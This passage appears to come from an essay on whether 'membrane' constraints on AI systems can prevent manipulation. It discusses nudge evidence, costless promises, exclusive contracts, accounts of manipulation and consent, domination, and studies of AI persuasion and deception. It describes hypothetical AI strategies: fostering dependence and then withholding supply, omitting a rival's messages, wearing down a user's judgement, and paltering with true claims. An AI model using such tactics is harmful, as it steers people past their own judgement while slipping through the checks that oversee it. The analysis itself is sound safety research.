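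Most of the difference comes from which studies get published. The median treated group had about 480 people in the journal sample and about 10,000 in the government trials. A small trial can detect only a large effect, so if researchers and journals drop trials without significant results, the average effect in the remaining trials is too large. In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) estimated that a trial without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Their final estimate is that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest, since the academic studies more often approached people in person and the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

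The government figures may also be somewhat biased. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, reanalysed the same trials and found signs of selective reporting, especially of results in which a nudge had backfired. They call this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. Of the 32 analysis plans they checked from one of the units, 28 did not specify a sample size, so researchers could have stopped collecting data when the result looked good.

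Researchers also dispute how large the effect of nudges is across the published studies. A widely cited meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues found a small to medium average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for selective publication in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.11, with weak evidence that the effect was real. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also argued against the optimistic reading of the data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, published in the same journal.

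Surroundings may still matter considerably. Maier and colleagues found clear evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or reminders, but the evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not. DellaVigna and Linos left out the only government trial that changed a default, explaining that nudge units can rarely make such changes. Their estimate of 1.4 points therefore mostly reflects the effect of well-written letters.

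The direct evidence on defaults is stronger but imprecise. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) puts the effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations, based on 14 estimates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Making an option inconvenient had a similar effect, 0.67, but that figure comes from only five estimates. If researchers publish default studies as selectively as other nudge studies, the true effects are smaller.

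Thinking carefully may not help much against a nudge. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, people are equally susceptible whether they decide automatically or deliberately, and whether or not they are told about the nudge. Whether they already wanted the option does matter. This fits the pension example, in which the employee knew about the default and had a good reason to accept it. The finding also suggests that nudges are better at getting people to act on wishes they already have than at giving them new ones.

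The government trials also tested something much weaker than a capable AI system could use. A unit typically wrote a few versions of a letter and sent each to thousands of people. DellaVigna and Linos note that their figure averages over all versions, and an agency can adopt whichever worked best. A system that adjusted a person's surroundings every day and observed their responses could find what worked best on that particular person. The trials don't show how much more this would achieve. But even an effect of 1.4 percentage points would change what 14,000 people in a million do, which could decide a close vote.

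### Making people dependent

Nudges leave people's main options in place, but over a longer period a system could change what people are able to do. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes an AI system that runs the economy until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops. The commenter gave this case as a reason to doubt that any finite list of prohibitions could guarantee humanity's survival.

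While the machines work, they produce food and electricity more cheaply than people can, so it makes sense for each household to buy from them and for each student to train for something else. But if nobody learns to run a power station after the machines take over, and a career lasts 40 years, the last person who knows how will retire within 40 years. People can lose the skill this way without anyone reasoning badly, and without the system ever touching anyone's mind or body.

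In the story's final step, the system does nothing, which by then is enough to kill everyone. Dalrymple's test permits this omission, just as it permits withholding a cure. Holding the system responsible would require comparing the outcome with a world in which it never took over the economy and people still knew how to feed themselves. A designer would have to choose that world as the baseline in advance and keep using it for decades, while the real world moved further away from it.

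The system could also use people's dependence without stopping the machines. Anyone who can't eat without its help has a strong reason to accept its terms, so the system can steer them on almost any subject. Lakin answers that breaking a promise of support would be theft. That might cover the shutdown, but it would not cover a supplier that kept every promise and then asked for more at each renewal.

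This thought experiment assumes that people keep nothing in reserve. Real governments store grain and fuel, and hospitals have their own generators. Such reserves are a good defence, but they cost money every year and seem wasteful while the machines work. It is hard to say whether people would maintain enough of them for 40 years, and trials that test a letter or a default option cannot settle this.

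### Promises that cost nothing

A single offer to one person is often harmless, because the person can refuse. If I offer you £10 for a book and you would rather keep it, you lose nothing by saying no. But offers can do harm when several people's decisions affect each other.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who wants to influence a game other people are playing. The outsider's only power is to make credible promises to pay the players, depending on what they all do. The outsider can't change the rules, forbid or force any move, or take money from the players. The $k$ in the title is the most the outsider will actually have to pay.

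Monderer and Tennenholtz assume very little about the players, only that none of them uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is never worse, whatever the other players do, and is sometimes better. The players don't have to guess what the others will do or trust them.

In their first example, which is benign, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The outsider wants them to choose different providers, and so promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast one and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user now does best with the fast provider and the second with the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing because neither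 condition is met.

The same method can make everybody worse off. Suppose two companies must each choose a file format, A or B. If both choose B, they get 3 each. If both choose A, an inferior format, they get 1 each. If they choose differently, they can't exchange files, and both get 0. An outsider who owns format A promises 10 to any company that chooses A while the other chooses B. Each company's payoffs are then:

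| Company's choice | If the other chooses A | If the other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A, before the promise | 1 | 0 |
| A, after the promise | 1 | 10 |
| B, before and after | 0 | 3 |

After the promise, A is better than B whatever the other company does, so both companies choose A and each gets 1 instead of 3. The outsider keeps the money because neither company chose A while the other chose B. A promise of 3 would have been enough, because A would then be as good as B if the other company chose B, and better if the other company chose A.

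Monderer and Tennenholtz give a formula for the price of any outcome $z$ in a finite game where every player has at least two strategies:

$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \max_{x_i} \big( U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \big)$$

Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $z_i$ is what the outsider wants player $i$ to do, $z_{-i}$ is what the outsider wants the other players to do, and $x_i$ is anything player $i$ could do instead. The outsider has to pay each player whatever they could gain by being the only one who doesn't do what the outsider wants. In the two-provider example, getting both users onto the fast provider would cost 1 + 1 = 2, because each user could gain 1 by being the only one to move to the slow provider. Getting both onto the slow provider would cost 4 + 4 = 8.

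The price is zero exactly when no player can gain by changing only their own choice, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. An outsider can therefore bring about any equilibrium without paying anything, however bad it is for the players. Two companies that both use format A are in an equilibrium, as are people who all stay on a poor social network because everyone else is there.

### What the outsider needs

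The players have to believe the promise. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026), which applies the method to transport, still explicitly assumes that they do. A human swindler might find it hard to persuade two companies that the money exists, but an AI system with funds could put it in escrow, with instructions to pay if the condition is met, and take it back if not.

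The outsider also has to see what the players do and know their payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when players have private information, an outsider can't in general get the desired outcome for free, though it can in some kinds of auction. If the owner of format A didn't know how much the companies valued B, a promise of 3 might be too small. A larger promise would be safer and would still cost nothing if it worked. The cheapest plan can also be hard to find. If the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

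The companies could defend themselves with a binding agreement to choose B, which is much easier for two companies to make than for a million strangers. The agreement has to be enforceable, because each company would still do better with A after both had promised to choose B. If the outsider has promised 10, the companies could do even better by agreeing that one will choose A and the other B, then taking 5 each from the 10 that the outsider would have to pay.

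Real people also turn down offers because they find them insulting or distrust whoever makes them. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave out such motives unless the payoffs already include them. For example, a company that hated the owner of format A enough to give up 10 would not be swayed by the offer.

### Contracts that each buyer is willing to sign

Exclusive contracts work on a similar principle. A monopolist asks its customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. The customers would be better off with competition, so they might demand compensation. Chicago school economists argued that this would make exclusion unprofitable, since customers lose more from a monopoly price than the monopolist gains.

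*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) shows how that argument can fail. Suppose there are 100 customers, and a rival needs at least 15 to produce efficiently. If 86 sign, only 14 are left, and the rival stays away. A customer who expects enough others to sign expects no rival either way, so they lose nothing by signing and will do it for almost no payment. A customer who expects everyone else to refuse should refuse too. Either expectation is self-fulfilling if all the customers share it, but if they expect each other to sign, they end up paying a monopoly price.

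The monopolist may not have to rely on pessimism. In a 2000 comment, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston stressed that a seller has a stronger method if it can make different offers to different buyers. A numerical example in the 1991 paper shows why. There are again 100 customers, but now the monopolist needs 90 signatures. Each customer loses 14 if there is no competition, and the monopolist gains 10 per customer. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the total gain of 1,000.

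But the monopolist can approach customers one at a time, in public, and pay the first 70 in full, at a cost of 980. It then needs 20 more signatures from the remaining 30 customers. If the next ten all refused, the monopolist would still gain by paying the last 20 their full 14 each, because that would cost 280 and the remaining 30 customers are worth 300 to it. The ten know this, so they know that refusing can't bring in the rival, and they sign for nothing. By the same reasoning, the monopolist doesn't have to pay the others either. It has spent at most 980 to gain 1,000. The first 70 customers are no worse off, and the remaining 30 lose 14 each, or 420 in total.

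The automated economy could come about in much the same way, even if everyone saw the danger, and the AI system would not need a contract. Suppose a supplier run by people needs 15 customers in every 100 to stay in business. Once 86 have switched to an automated supplier, the one run by people closes, and the 14 who wanted to keep it have to switch too. Someone who expects this gains nothing by paying extra to support it in the meantime.

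It is uncertain how often sellers exclude rivals this way. In their reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) said that such exclusion is possible only under limited conditions. Firms must need a minimum scale, and the victims must expect exclusion to succeed and be unable to coordinate against it. They also noted that the facts of the three leading US Supreme Court cases did not fit their theory, and that exclusive contracts often have legitimate purposes.

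Laboratory experiments support the basic effect. In *Naked Exclusion*, Boone, Müller and Suetens found that sellers often kept out a more efficient rival. Buyers were more likely to sign when the payment was higher. This departs from the simplest version of the theory, in which a buyer who expects exclusion anyway will sign for almost nothing.

In experiments reported in *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), some buyers could communicate before they decided. When the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, communication made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. But when buyers could communicate, sellers who could make unequal offers excluded the rival more often than sellers who could not. They tended to divide the buyers by winning over some with a good offer, which left the others with little reason to resist.

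The evidence on secret offers is mixed. In the working paper, Landeo and Spier (2008) reported that secret offers weakened the seller. Boone and colleagues found that unequal offers increased exclusion only when the seller made them secretly and one after another. Both results may be right, since the experiments differed in design, but together they give little support to a rule that all offers must be public.

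In a further experiment, Landeo and Spier (2012, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*) added the rival as a fourth participant and found that communication between the rival and the buyers helped the buyers coordinate on the outcome they preferred. This protects the buyers only if the rival can reach them. If the buyers found suppliers through an assistant that also worked for the monopolist, the assistant could leave the rival's message out of its summary.

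## When is influence through a permitted channel manipulation?

The outsider who got two companies to adopt a worse file format never lied to them, and the prosecutor reported every result in full. Both would stay within a membrane constraint, yet many people would say they manipulated somebody. "Manipulation" usually refers to influence that is neither coercion, which leaves someone no acceptable alternative, nor rational persuasion, which gives them reasons to weigh. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes, so a designer who wants to forbid manipulation has to choose between definitions that cover different actions.

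Four cases illustrate the differences. An assistant writes a town councillor a briefing about a proposed sports centre; every sentence is true, but the briefing omits the running costs. An employer's software puts new staff into a particular pension fund unless they choose another. A developer offers a homeowner three times what their house is worth. A nurse persuades a hesitant patient to accept a vaccine by honestly explaining its benefits and risks.

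### What makes influence manipulative?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means influencing someone without their thinking at all, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly anything people call manipulation works that way. A guilt trip, for example, succeeds only because its target thinks about what they owe somebody. If manipulation is instead defined as any influence other than rational argument, the definition includes far too much, such as dressing well for a job interview or showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does.

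Some philosophers now say that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, and uses the person's own reasoning to do it. This account fits influence through permitted channels better, but it is unclear whether the reasons that count depend on the person's evidence or on the facts. The judge in the prosecutor example responds perfectly to the evidence she has, but she still sends 30 innocent people to prison.

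Trickery accounts treat deception as one kind of manipulation. In 1996, Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. For example, beliefs should be true, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Noggle used the influencer's own view of these ideals, so a salesman who believes his own false claims does not manipulate anyone by making them. Other philosophers judge by what is actually true or appropriate. Neither version easily covers nagging and peer pressure, which need not trick anyone.

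Pressure accounts were designed for such cases. In an early example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with her. The patient could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Few philosophers think that all manipulation is pressure, and several say that it can be either pressure or trickery. This view fits the examples but doesn't explain what pressure and trickery have in common. Noggle argued in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake, because a person who gives in to manipulative pressure acts against their own better judgement.

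*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. In one example, your friends know you shouldn't drink but parade perfect martinis in front of you. You can see what they are doing and take it into account, so they haven't manipulated you. In another example, friends who want you to stay sober post true articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know you will see them. You decide not to drink, which you also think is best, but these friends have manipulated you because you didn't know they had influenced your decision.

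An influence can be hidden in this sense even when the person sees the message. Smokers understand roughly why there are graphic warnings on cigarette packets. If the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to put them there, so that people would drink instead of smoking, the warnings would be just as visible, but smokers would be wrong about their purpose. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation also requires that the influencer intends to hide the influence and that the influence affects the person's decision.

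Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation* (2021) that manipulation can be completely open. A father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, although his purpose is obvious. A worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the colleague will lose a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that an open temptation is coercion if the person cannot resist it, and that someone who can resist but doesn't has simply acted on bad reasons.

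Klenk's other objection is harder to answer. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices, so whether someone is manipulating depends on how alert the target is. Teaching people to spot manipulation could then abolish it, which seems especially doubtful for nudges, since they appear to work about as well on people who know about them.

Klenk proposes instead that a manipulator chooses a method because it will work and doesn't care whether it shows the person any reasons they have to do what the manipulator wants. The method may still reveal good reasons. *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a politician who cares nothing about the environment but gives voters sound arguments for protecting it because sound arguments win votes. The voters reason well and reach a true conclusion, but on Klenk's account the politician manipulates them.

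This definition also applies to software that has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, classifies influence by what explains the choice of method. A video recommender selects whatever keeps people watching, without aiming to show them reasons to watch, so he counts its influence as manipulative whatever its designers intended. A definition that required a human intention to mislead would exclude a system that learned the same methods by trial and error.

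### Where the accounts disagree

Applied to the four cases, the accounts give these results:

| What makes it manipulation | One-sided briefing | Default fund | Generous offer | Honest vaccine advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | Only if staff never think about it | No | No |
| Trickery | Yes, if the writer thinks the costs matter | No, if the employer thinks the fund is a good choice | No | No |
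| Pressure | No | Slightly, if leaving takes effort | Perhaps, if the owner is desperate | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if it passes for a balanced summary | Yes, if it secretly relies on inertia | No, but it may be coercion | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes, if the writer cared only about the vote | Usually | Usually not | Not from the nurse |

Whether the briefing is manipulative depends on more than its text, and checking every sentence for accuracy would find nothing wrong in any version. Under the trickery account, it depends on what the writer believes about the running costs. Under the hidden influence account, it depends on what the councillor takes the document to be. The heading "The case for the sports centre" would make the influence open, so Susser and colleagues would have little reason to object. But Klenk's complaint would remain if the writer chose each fact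 only for its effect on the vote.

The employer may have to choose some default, but still needs an acceptable reason for choosing this one. Defenders of defaults point out that every form needs some initial setting, just as a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job off the train just before the doors close.

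Susser and colleagues think that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are acceptable, because they are visible and correct people's weaknesses. They worry more about influence aimed at a particular person's weaknesses. If the pension software learned which employees never read forms and gave only them the fund with the highest fees, the form would look as ordinary as before. Klenk counts more influence as manipulative, including some well-meant defaults, because the designer picks what works without trying to show people why the option is good. But he thinks manipulation can often be permissible, as when parents deal with young children.

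Susser and colleagues' definition of coercion is ambiguous. They describe it both as an incentive that nobody could be expected to resist and as the removal of every acceptable alternative. For threats, the two usually coincide, but the developer's offer may be irresistible while leaving the homeowner free to stay in a house they like. It seems wrong to call that coercion. If the homeowner is about to lose the house because of debts, the offer is harder to judge, especially if the developer helped cause them.

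Some offers change the situation so much that nobody has to influence what people think. In an example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but hospital rules force her to admit him anyway. He tricks the officer, but he defeats the psychiatrist by using the rules against her. The political scientist William Riker called this kind of tactic "structuring the world so you can win".

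The two companies that adopted the worse file format were in the psychiatrist's position. They understood the promise and responded sensibly to it, so the promise is not manipulation under most of the accounts in the table. Some philosophers, such as Claudia Mills, prefer to reserve the word "manipulation" for interference with a person's mind. A designer who followed Mills would need a separate rule for influence through offers and surroundings.

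On every account, the nurse does not manipulate the patient. But suppose a system whose only aim is to raise vaccination rates tests thousands of messages, finds that the nurse's words work best, and sends them to the patient. It would have sent a lie if the lie had tested better. On Klenk's account, the system manipulates the patient with the same words that the nurse used honestly.

The result is strange, but the risk is real, since the system will stay honest only while honesty works. The result also makes the definition hard to apply. Klenk suggests comparing the method the influencer chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons, but in the vaccine case both methods produce the same message. He accepts that he still has to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

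### Is manipulation always wrong?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a bomb is manipulating the terrorist, and most people would want him to succeed. One common view is that there is always some moral reason against manipulation, which stronger reasons can outweigh. Another is that in some settings there is no moral reason against it, as when a footballer feints to the left to mislead a defender.

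People object to manipulation even when it benefits them, so harm, the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, seems incomplete. The usual alternative is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. Sarah Buss disputes this, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that courtship, for example, could hardly exist without some manipulation. A Kantian explanation is that the manipulator uses a person as a tool. Renzo applies this even to manipulation for a person's own good, arguing that a manipulator who helps someone reach their own goal still denies them the freedom to choose whether and how to pursue it.

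Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If she is right, a designer could build a system that respects people's rights without having to define manipulation. But it is hard to find a right that covers every clear case, such as a father making his daughter feel guilty about a holiday. If the right he infringes is a right against manipulation, the designer still needs the definition.

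### Why consent does not settle the matter

A rule could instead depend on whether the person agreed to the influence. The surgeon in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* differs from an attacker because the patient has given permission. Critch's boundary protocols would set out how one party may properly open its boundary to another.

Critch has said more about what such protocols should achieve than about how they would work. He thinks of a corrigible AI system as one that opens its own boundary so that people can change it, and he wants rules for when and how it should do so. The cells of an embryo build a body together by opening and closing junctions between them, and Critch hopes the same pattern could show when people should let other people's preferences influence them.

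A protocol for surgery would have to establish that the patient understood the operation and freely agreed to it. Suppose the surgeon truthfully says that 90% of patients survive, knowing that more people would refuse if told that 10% die, and the patient signs the consent form. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can invalidate consent, but they disagree about whether this kind of framing is manipulation. The protocol can't use the signature to settle that question, because whether the signature is valid consent depends on the answer.

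Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, notes that philosophers most often explain the power of consent by its value for a person's autonomy, a picture he calls the "Gate Opener". The image suits membranes, but someone who controls what the owner knows can often get the owner to open the gate without using force.

Lakin faced a version of this problem when he distinguished violating a membrane from dissolving it. Injecting harmless saline into someone's arm without permission violates the membrane, while injecting a deadly poison dissolves it. A commenter asked about persuading someone to accept a vaccine. The needle goes into the arm in all three cases, so the difference between the saline and the vaccine has to be in how the injector got permission.

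Another commenter replied that a membrane is a filter whose owner decides what to let in and what to keep out. The commenter argued that manipulation can change the filter's settings, so that the owner voluntarily lets in harmful things.

For example, an assistant might spend a month pointing out its user's mistakes, all of them real, until the user stops trusting their judgement. It then offers to approve routine purchases for them, and the user agrees. From then on, any bad purchase it approves has the user's permission. The harmful step came before any purchase, and the infiltration formula would not have detected it because the criticism arrived as ordinary conversation. Gaslighting, which makes people doubt their sense of what is real, works in a similar way and can leave its victims more open to further manipulation.

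A ban on changing people's filters would be too broad, because education changes them too. A good statistics course makes students trust some claims less and others more, and its teacher hopes the change will last. A rule that allowed the course but prohibited the assistant's month of criticism would have to depend on whether the changed filters serve the person better, or on whether the method showed the person good reasons to change. Either test would raise the same disagreements as before.

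Permission can also be valid but limited. Critch gives the example of an electrician who comes to repair your thermostat. You let them into your home and give them access to the device. If they rig the thermostat to send your mother a message from your email account, they have used that access for something you never agreed to, even if the message asks her to bring wire cutters.

Critch calls the electrician's permission a scope. It covers the means as well as the result, so the electrician may not sneak in later to unplug a heater, even to prevent an electrical fault. Critch doesn't want the scope to be too strict, and an electrician who overhears your phone call and makes a joke has done nothing wrong. An AI assistant's scope might allow it to read your calendar to arrange meetings, but not to work out when you will be tired and likely to accept a sales offer.

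Stating the purpose stops the electrician from sending emails, but not from recommending a rewiring job the house doesn't need. That advice concerns electrical repairs, which is what you hired them for. You are free to say no, but you depend on the electrician because you can't judge the wiring yourself. An assistant that people use for advice is always in this position, so limits on its purpose would leave much of its influence unrestricted.

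### Side constraints and domination

William D'Alessandro, a philosopher who has written about AI safety, pointed out that membrane-based ethics has much in common with a libertarian tradition going back at least to Robert Nozick in the 1970s. He urged membrane theorists to read that literature to avoid reinventing it, and to consider the republican debate about non-interference and non-domination.

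Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what one may do to others, rather than as goals to be achieved as fully as possible. A side constraint against assault forbids assaulting one person even to prevent five other assaults, whereas a goal of minimising assaults could justify it. Dalrymple's membrane rule has the same structure as a side constraint, since it limits only the system's own conduct.

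People can waive side constraints by consenting, and Nozick held that free exchanges between people who are entitled to what they trade are just, however unequal the result. Lakin has proposed a similar moral starting point, in which each person is sovereign over what only they can control and further duties come from agreements. On this view, a passing farmer who fails to save a man with a heart attack does not harm him, but a doctor who had agreed to treat him and failed to do so would. The customers who signed exclusive contracts also agreed, one at a time, but the combined effect was that they paid a monopoly price. A side constraint applied to each agreement separately would not have forbidden any of them.

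Philosophical republicans, such as Philip Pettit, think that counting acts of interference misses part of what makes people unfree. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never gives him orders or hits him, so the slave suffers no interference. But the master could start at any time, and nothing would stop him. Republicans call this domination, meaning the power to interfere with someone at will and without any effective check.

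Domination doesn't require interference, because people adjust to power before anyone uses it. A slave flatters his master, avoids subjects that annoy him and drops plans he might dislike. The better this works, the less reason the master has to interfere, so counting interferences would make the slave seem freest when he is most afraid.

The automated economy could become a kind master of this sort. People who can't eat without the system have reason to please it, even if it keeps every promise and never makes a demand. They might vote against regulating it even if no one asked them to. No information would bypass anyone's senses, so infiltration would stay at zero, and a power that the system never uses would cause no prediction errors under Dalrymple's test. None of the accounts of manipulation would clearly apply either, because the system need not be trying to influence anyone.

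Defenders of non-interference reply that a power matters only as far as its holder is likely to use it. If a slave would suffer for being rude, the slave is already less free to be so, and their view can account for that. They also object that almost everyone could be at the mercy of their neighbours if enough of the neighbours joined forces. The first reply has some force, but it means that a designer can't judge a system only by what it has done so far. The designer must also estimate what the system would do if people stopped cooperating, which is difficult when everyone cooperates.

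A membrane constraint could reduce domination if the system had no way to remove it. A master whom the law reliably prevents from striking anyone has less power than one who merely chooses not to. Dalrymple's plan has this advantage, because an independent checker must approve the system's policy before the system can act. But the check covers only what the constraint covers, so a system that couldn't touch anyone's brain could still decide who gets food. Whoever could switch off the checker would also hold similar power over everyone the system serves.

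## Does a rule about information close the gap?

A designer could add a rule to the membrane constraint that limits what the system may communicate. The rule could ban false statements, misleading messages, or all messages to humans. A stricter rule makes the system less able to manipulate people by talking to them, but also less able to help them.

### How persuasive is AI?

Any such rule has to deal with systems that already persuade people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the three experiments on political issues, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale. AI moved their ratings 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 4.6 points further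 than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had studied its methods and practised against it. A limit on length and speed would therefore weaken an AI persuader, but the restricted AI still shifted opinions by about 10 points.

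Other experiments also suggest that AI is unusually persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Banning falsehood

The mildest rule about information forbids the system from saying anything false. Its designer must decide whether "false" means contrary to the facts or contrary to what the system believes. Under the first reading, the rule would forbid honest mistakes, and someone would have to establish the facts. The second would let the system repeat its own errors and would require someone to find out what it believed. The meaning of "lying" can't settle the choice, because no definition of it is universally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and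 Deception*.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested a simple truth rule in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI model with internet access checked the claims.

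| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with the accuracy instruction | 818 | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction removed about two-thirds of the model's power to promote conspiracy theories and did not detectably reduce its power to debunk them, which is a good result for such a simple rule. But part of the improvement arose because the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points across that 15%.

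When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, or between 7 and 8 points. This figure is a better guide to what a truth rule would achieve against a system with its own reasons to convince people, because such a system would not switch to arguing against the theory. The guide is still rough, because the model may have been more likely to argue for theories with more true evidence in their favor.

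A model can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. For example, it could suggest that the moon landings were faked by saying that NASA probably erased the original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, without adding that other recordings survive. Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment whose claims were most accurate. Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose in these conversations, by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 with the accuracy instruction.

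Newer models moved people further in a fourth experiment, which had 1,272 participants and gave four models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims for the theories were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by only 16.1 points, although 89% of its claims were false. The models differ in many other ways, but a system evidently doesn't have to lie most of the time to be very persuasive. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. The experiment did not give these models the accuracy instruction, so it doesn't show how well they could mislead people with true claims.

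People may not notice when it happens. In the experiment without safeguards, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories about as unbiased as the one that debunked them, and its arguments as stronger. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. But someone has to know a correction is needed, and a fact-checker who examines a misleading argument one claim at a time may find nothing to correct.

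A study of Facebook suggests that true stories can also do more damage than false ones outside the laboratory. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected the intentions of about 233 million American users. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured the effect of seeing a sample of the content. They then predicted the effect of the rest and accounted for how many people saw each link. Content that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw it. Unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times as much effect in total.

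Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after receiving it. Articles about such rare deaths were among the most viewed vaccine stories on Facebook, and MIT Sloan (2024) reported that much of the misleading content came from mainstream news organisations. Unflagged content isn't always accurate, since fact-checkers can't check everything. Still, a ban on falsehood would have left the articles about rare deaths up, and there is a good case for doing so, because people need to know about rare side effects.

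People wrote the articles in the study, but an AI system could decide who sees such articles. A system that ranks a news feed can show a hesitant reader five true reports of deaths and none on how rare such deaths are. It makes no statements of its own, so a rule that covers only its statements does not apply.

### Banning deception

A rule against deception would judge a message by its effect on someone's beliefs. Dalrymple conceded that the membrane rule was weak against persuasion and suggested additions, including a criterion by a writer called Mariven. The post *A criteron for deception* summarises it as "misinformation on expectation". Under it, a speaker deceives a listener if the speaker expects a statement to make the listener more surprised to learn the truth, as the speaker understands it.

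In symbols, speaker $A$ deceives listener $B$ with statement $s$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[-\log p_B(\omega \mid s)\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[-\log p_B(\omega)\big]$$

Here $\omega$ is the true state of the world, $p_B(\omega)$ is the probability the listener gives it before the statement $s$, and $p_B(\omega \mid s)$ is the probability afterwards. The quantity $-\log p$ is the listener's surprise, which is large if they thought the truth unlikely. The speaker computes the average $\mathbb{E}_A$ using their own view of the world and the listener.

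A buyer will purchase a product if they think it is scarce. The seller is 95% sure that the warehouse is full, while the buyer puts the chance at 50%. The seller truthfully says that only three are left on the shelf, expecting this to make the buyer 80% sure that the product is scarce. Under the seller's beliefs, the buyer's expected surprise at learning the truth rises from 1 bit to 0.95 × 2.32 + 0.05 × 0.32, or about 2.2 bits, so the seller deceives the buyer with a true statement.

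The criterion compares surprise, not how far apart the two people's beliefs are. The post gives the example of a patient describing strange symptoms to a cardiologist. The patient expects the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis that the patient currently thinks unlikely, so their beliefs will move apart. But the patient also expects the cardiologist to be right, so there is no deception.

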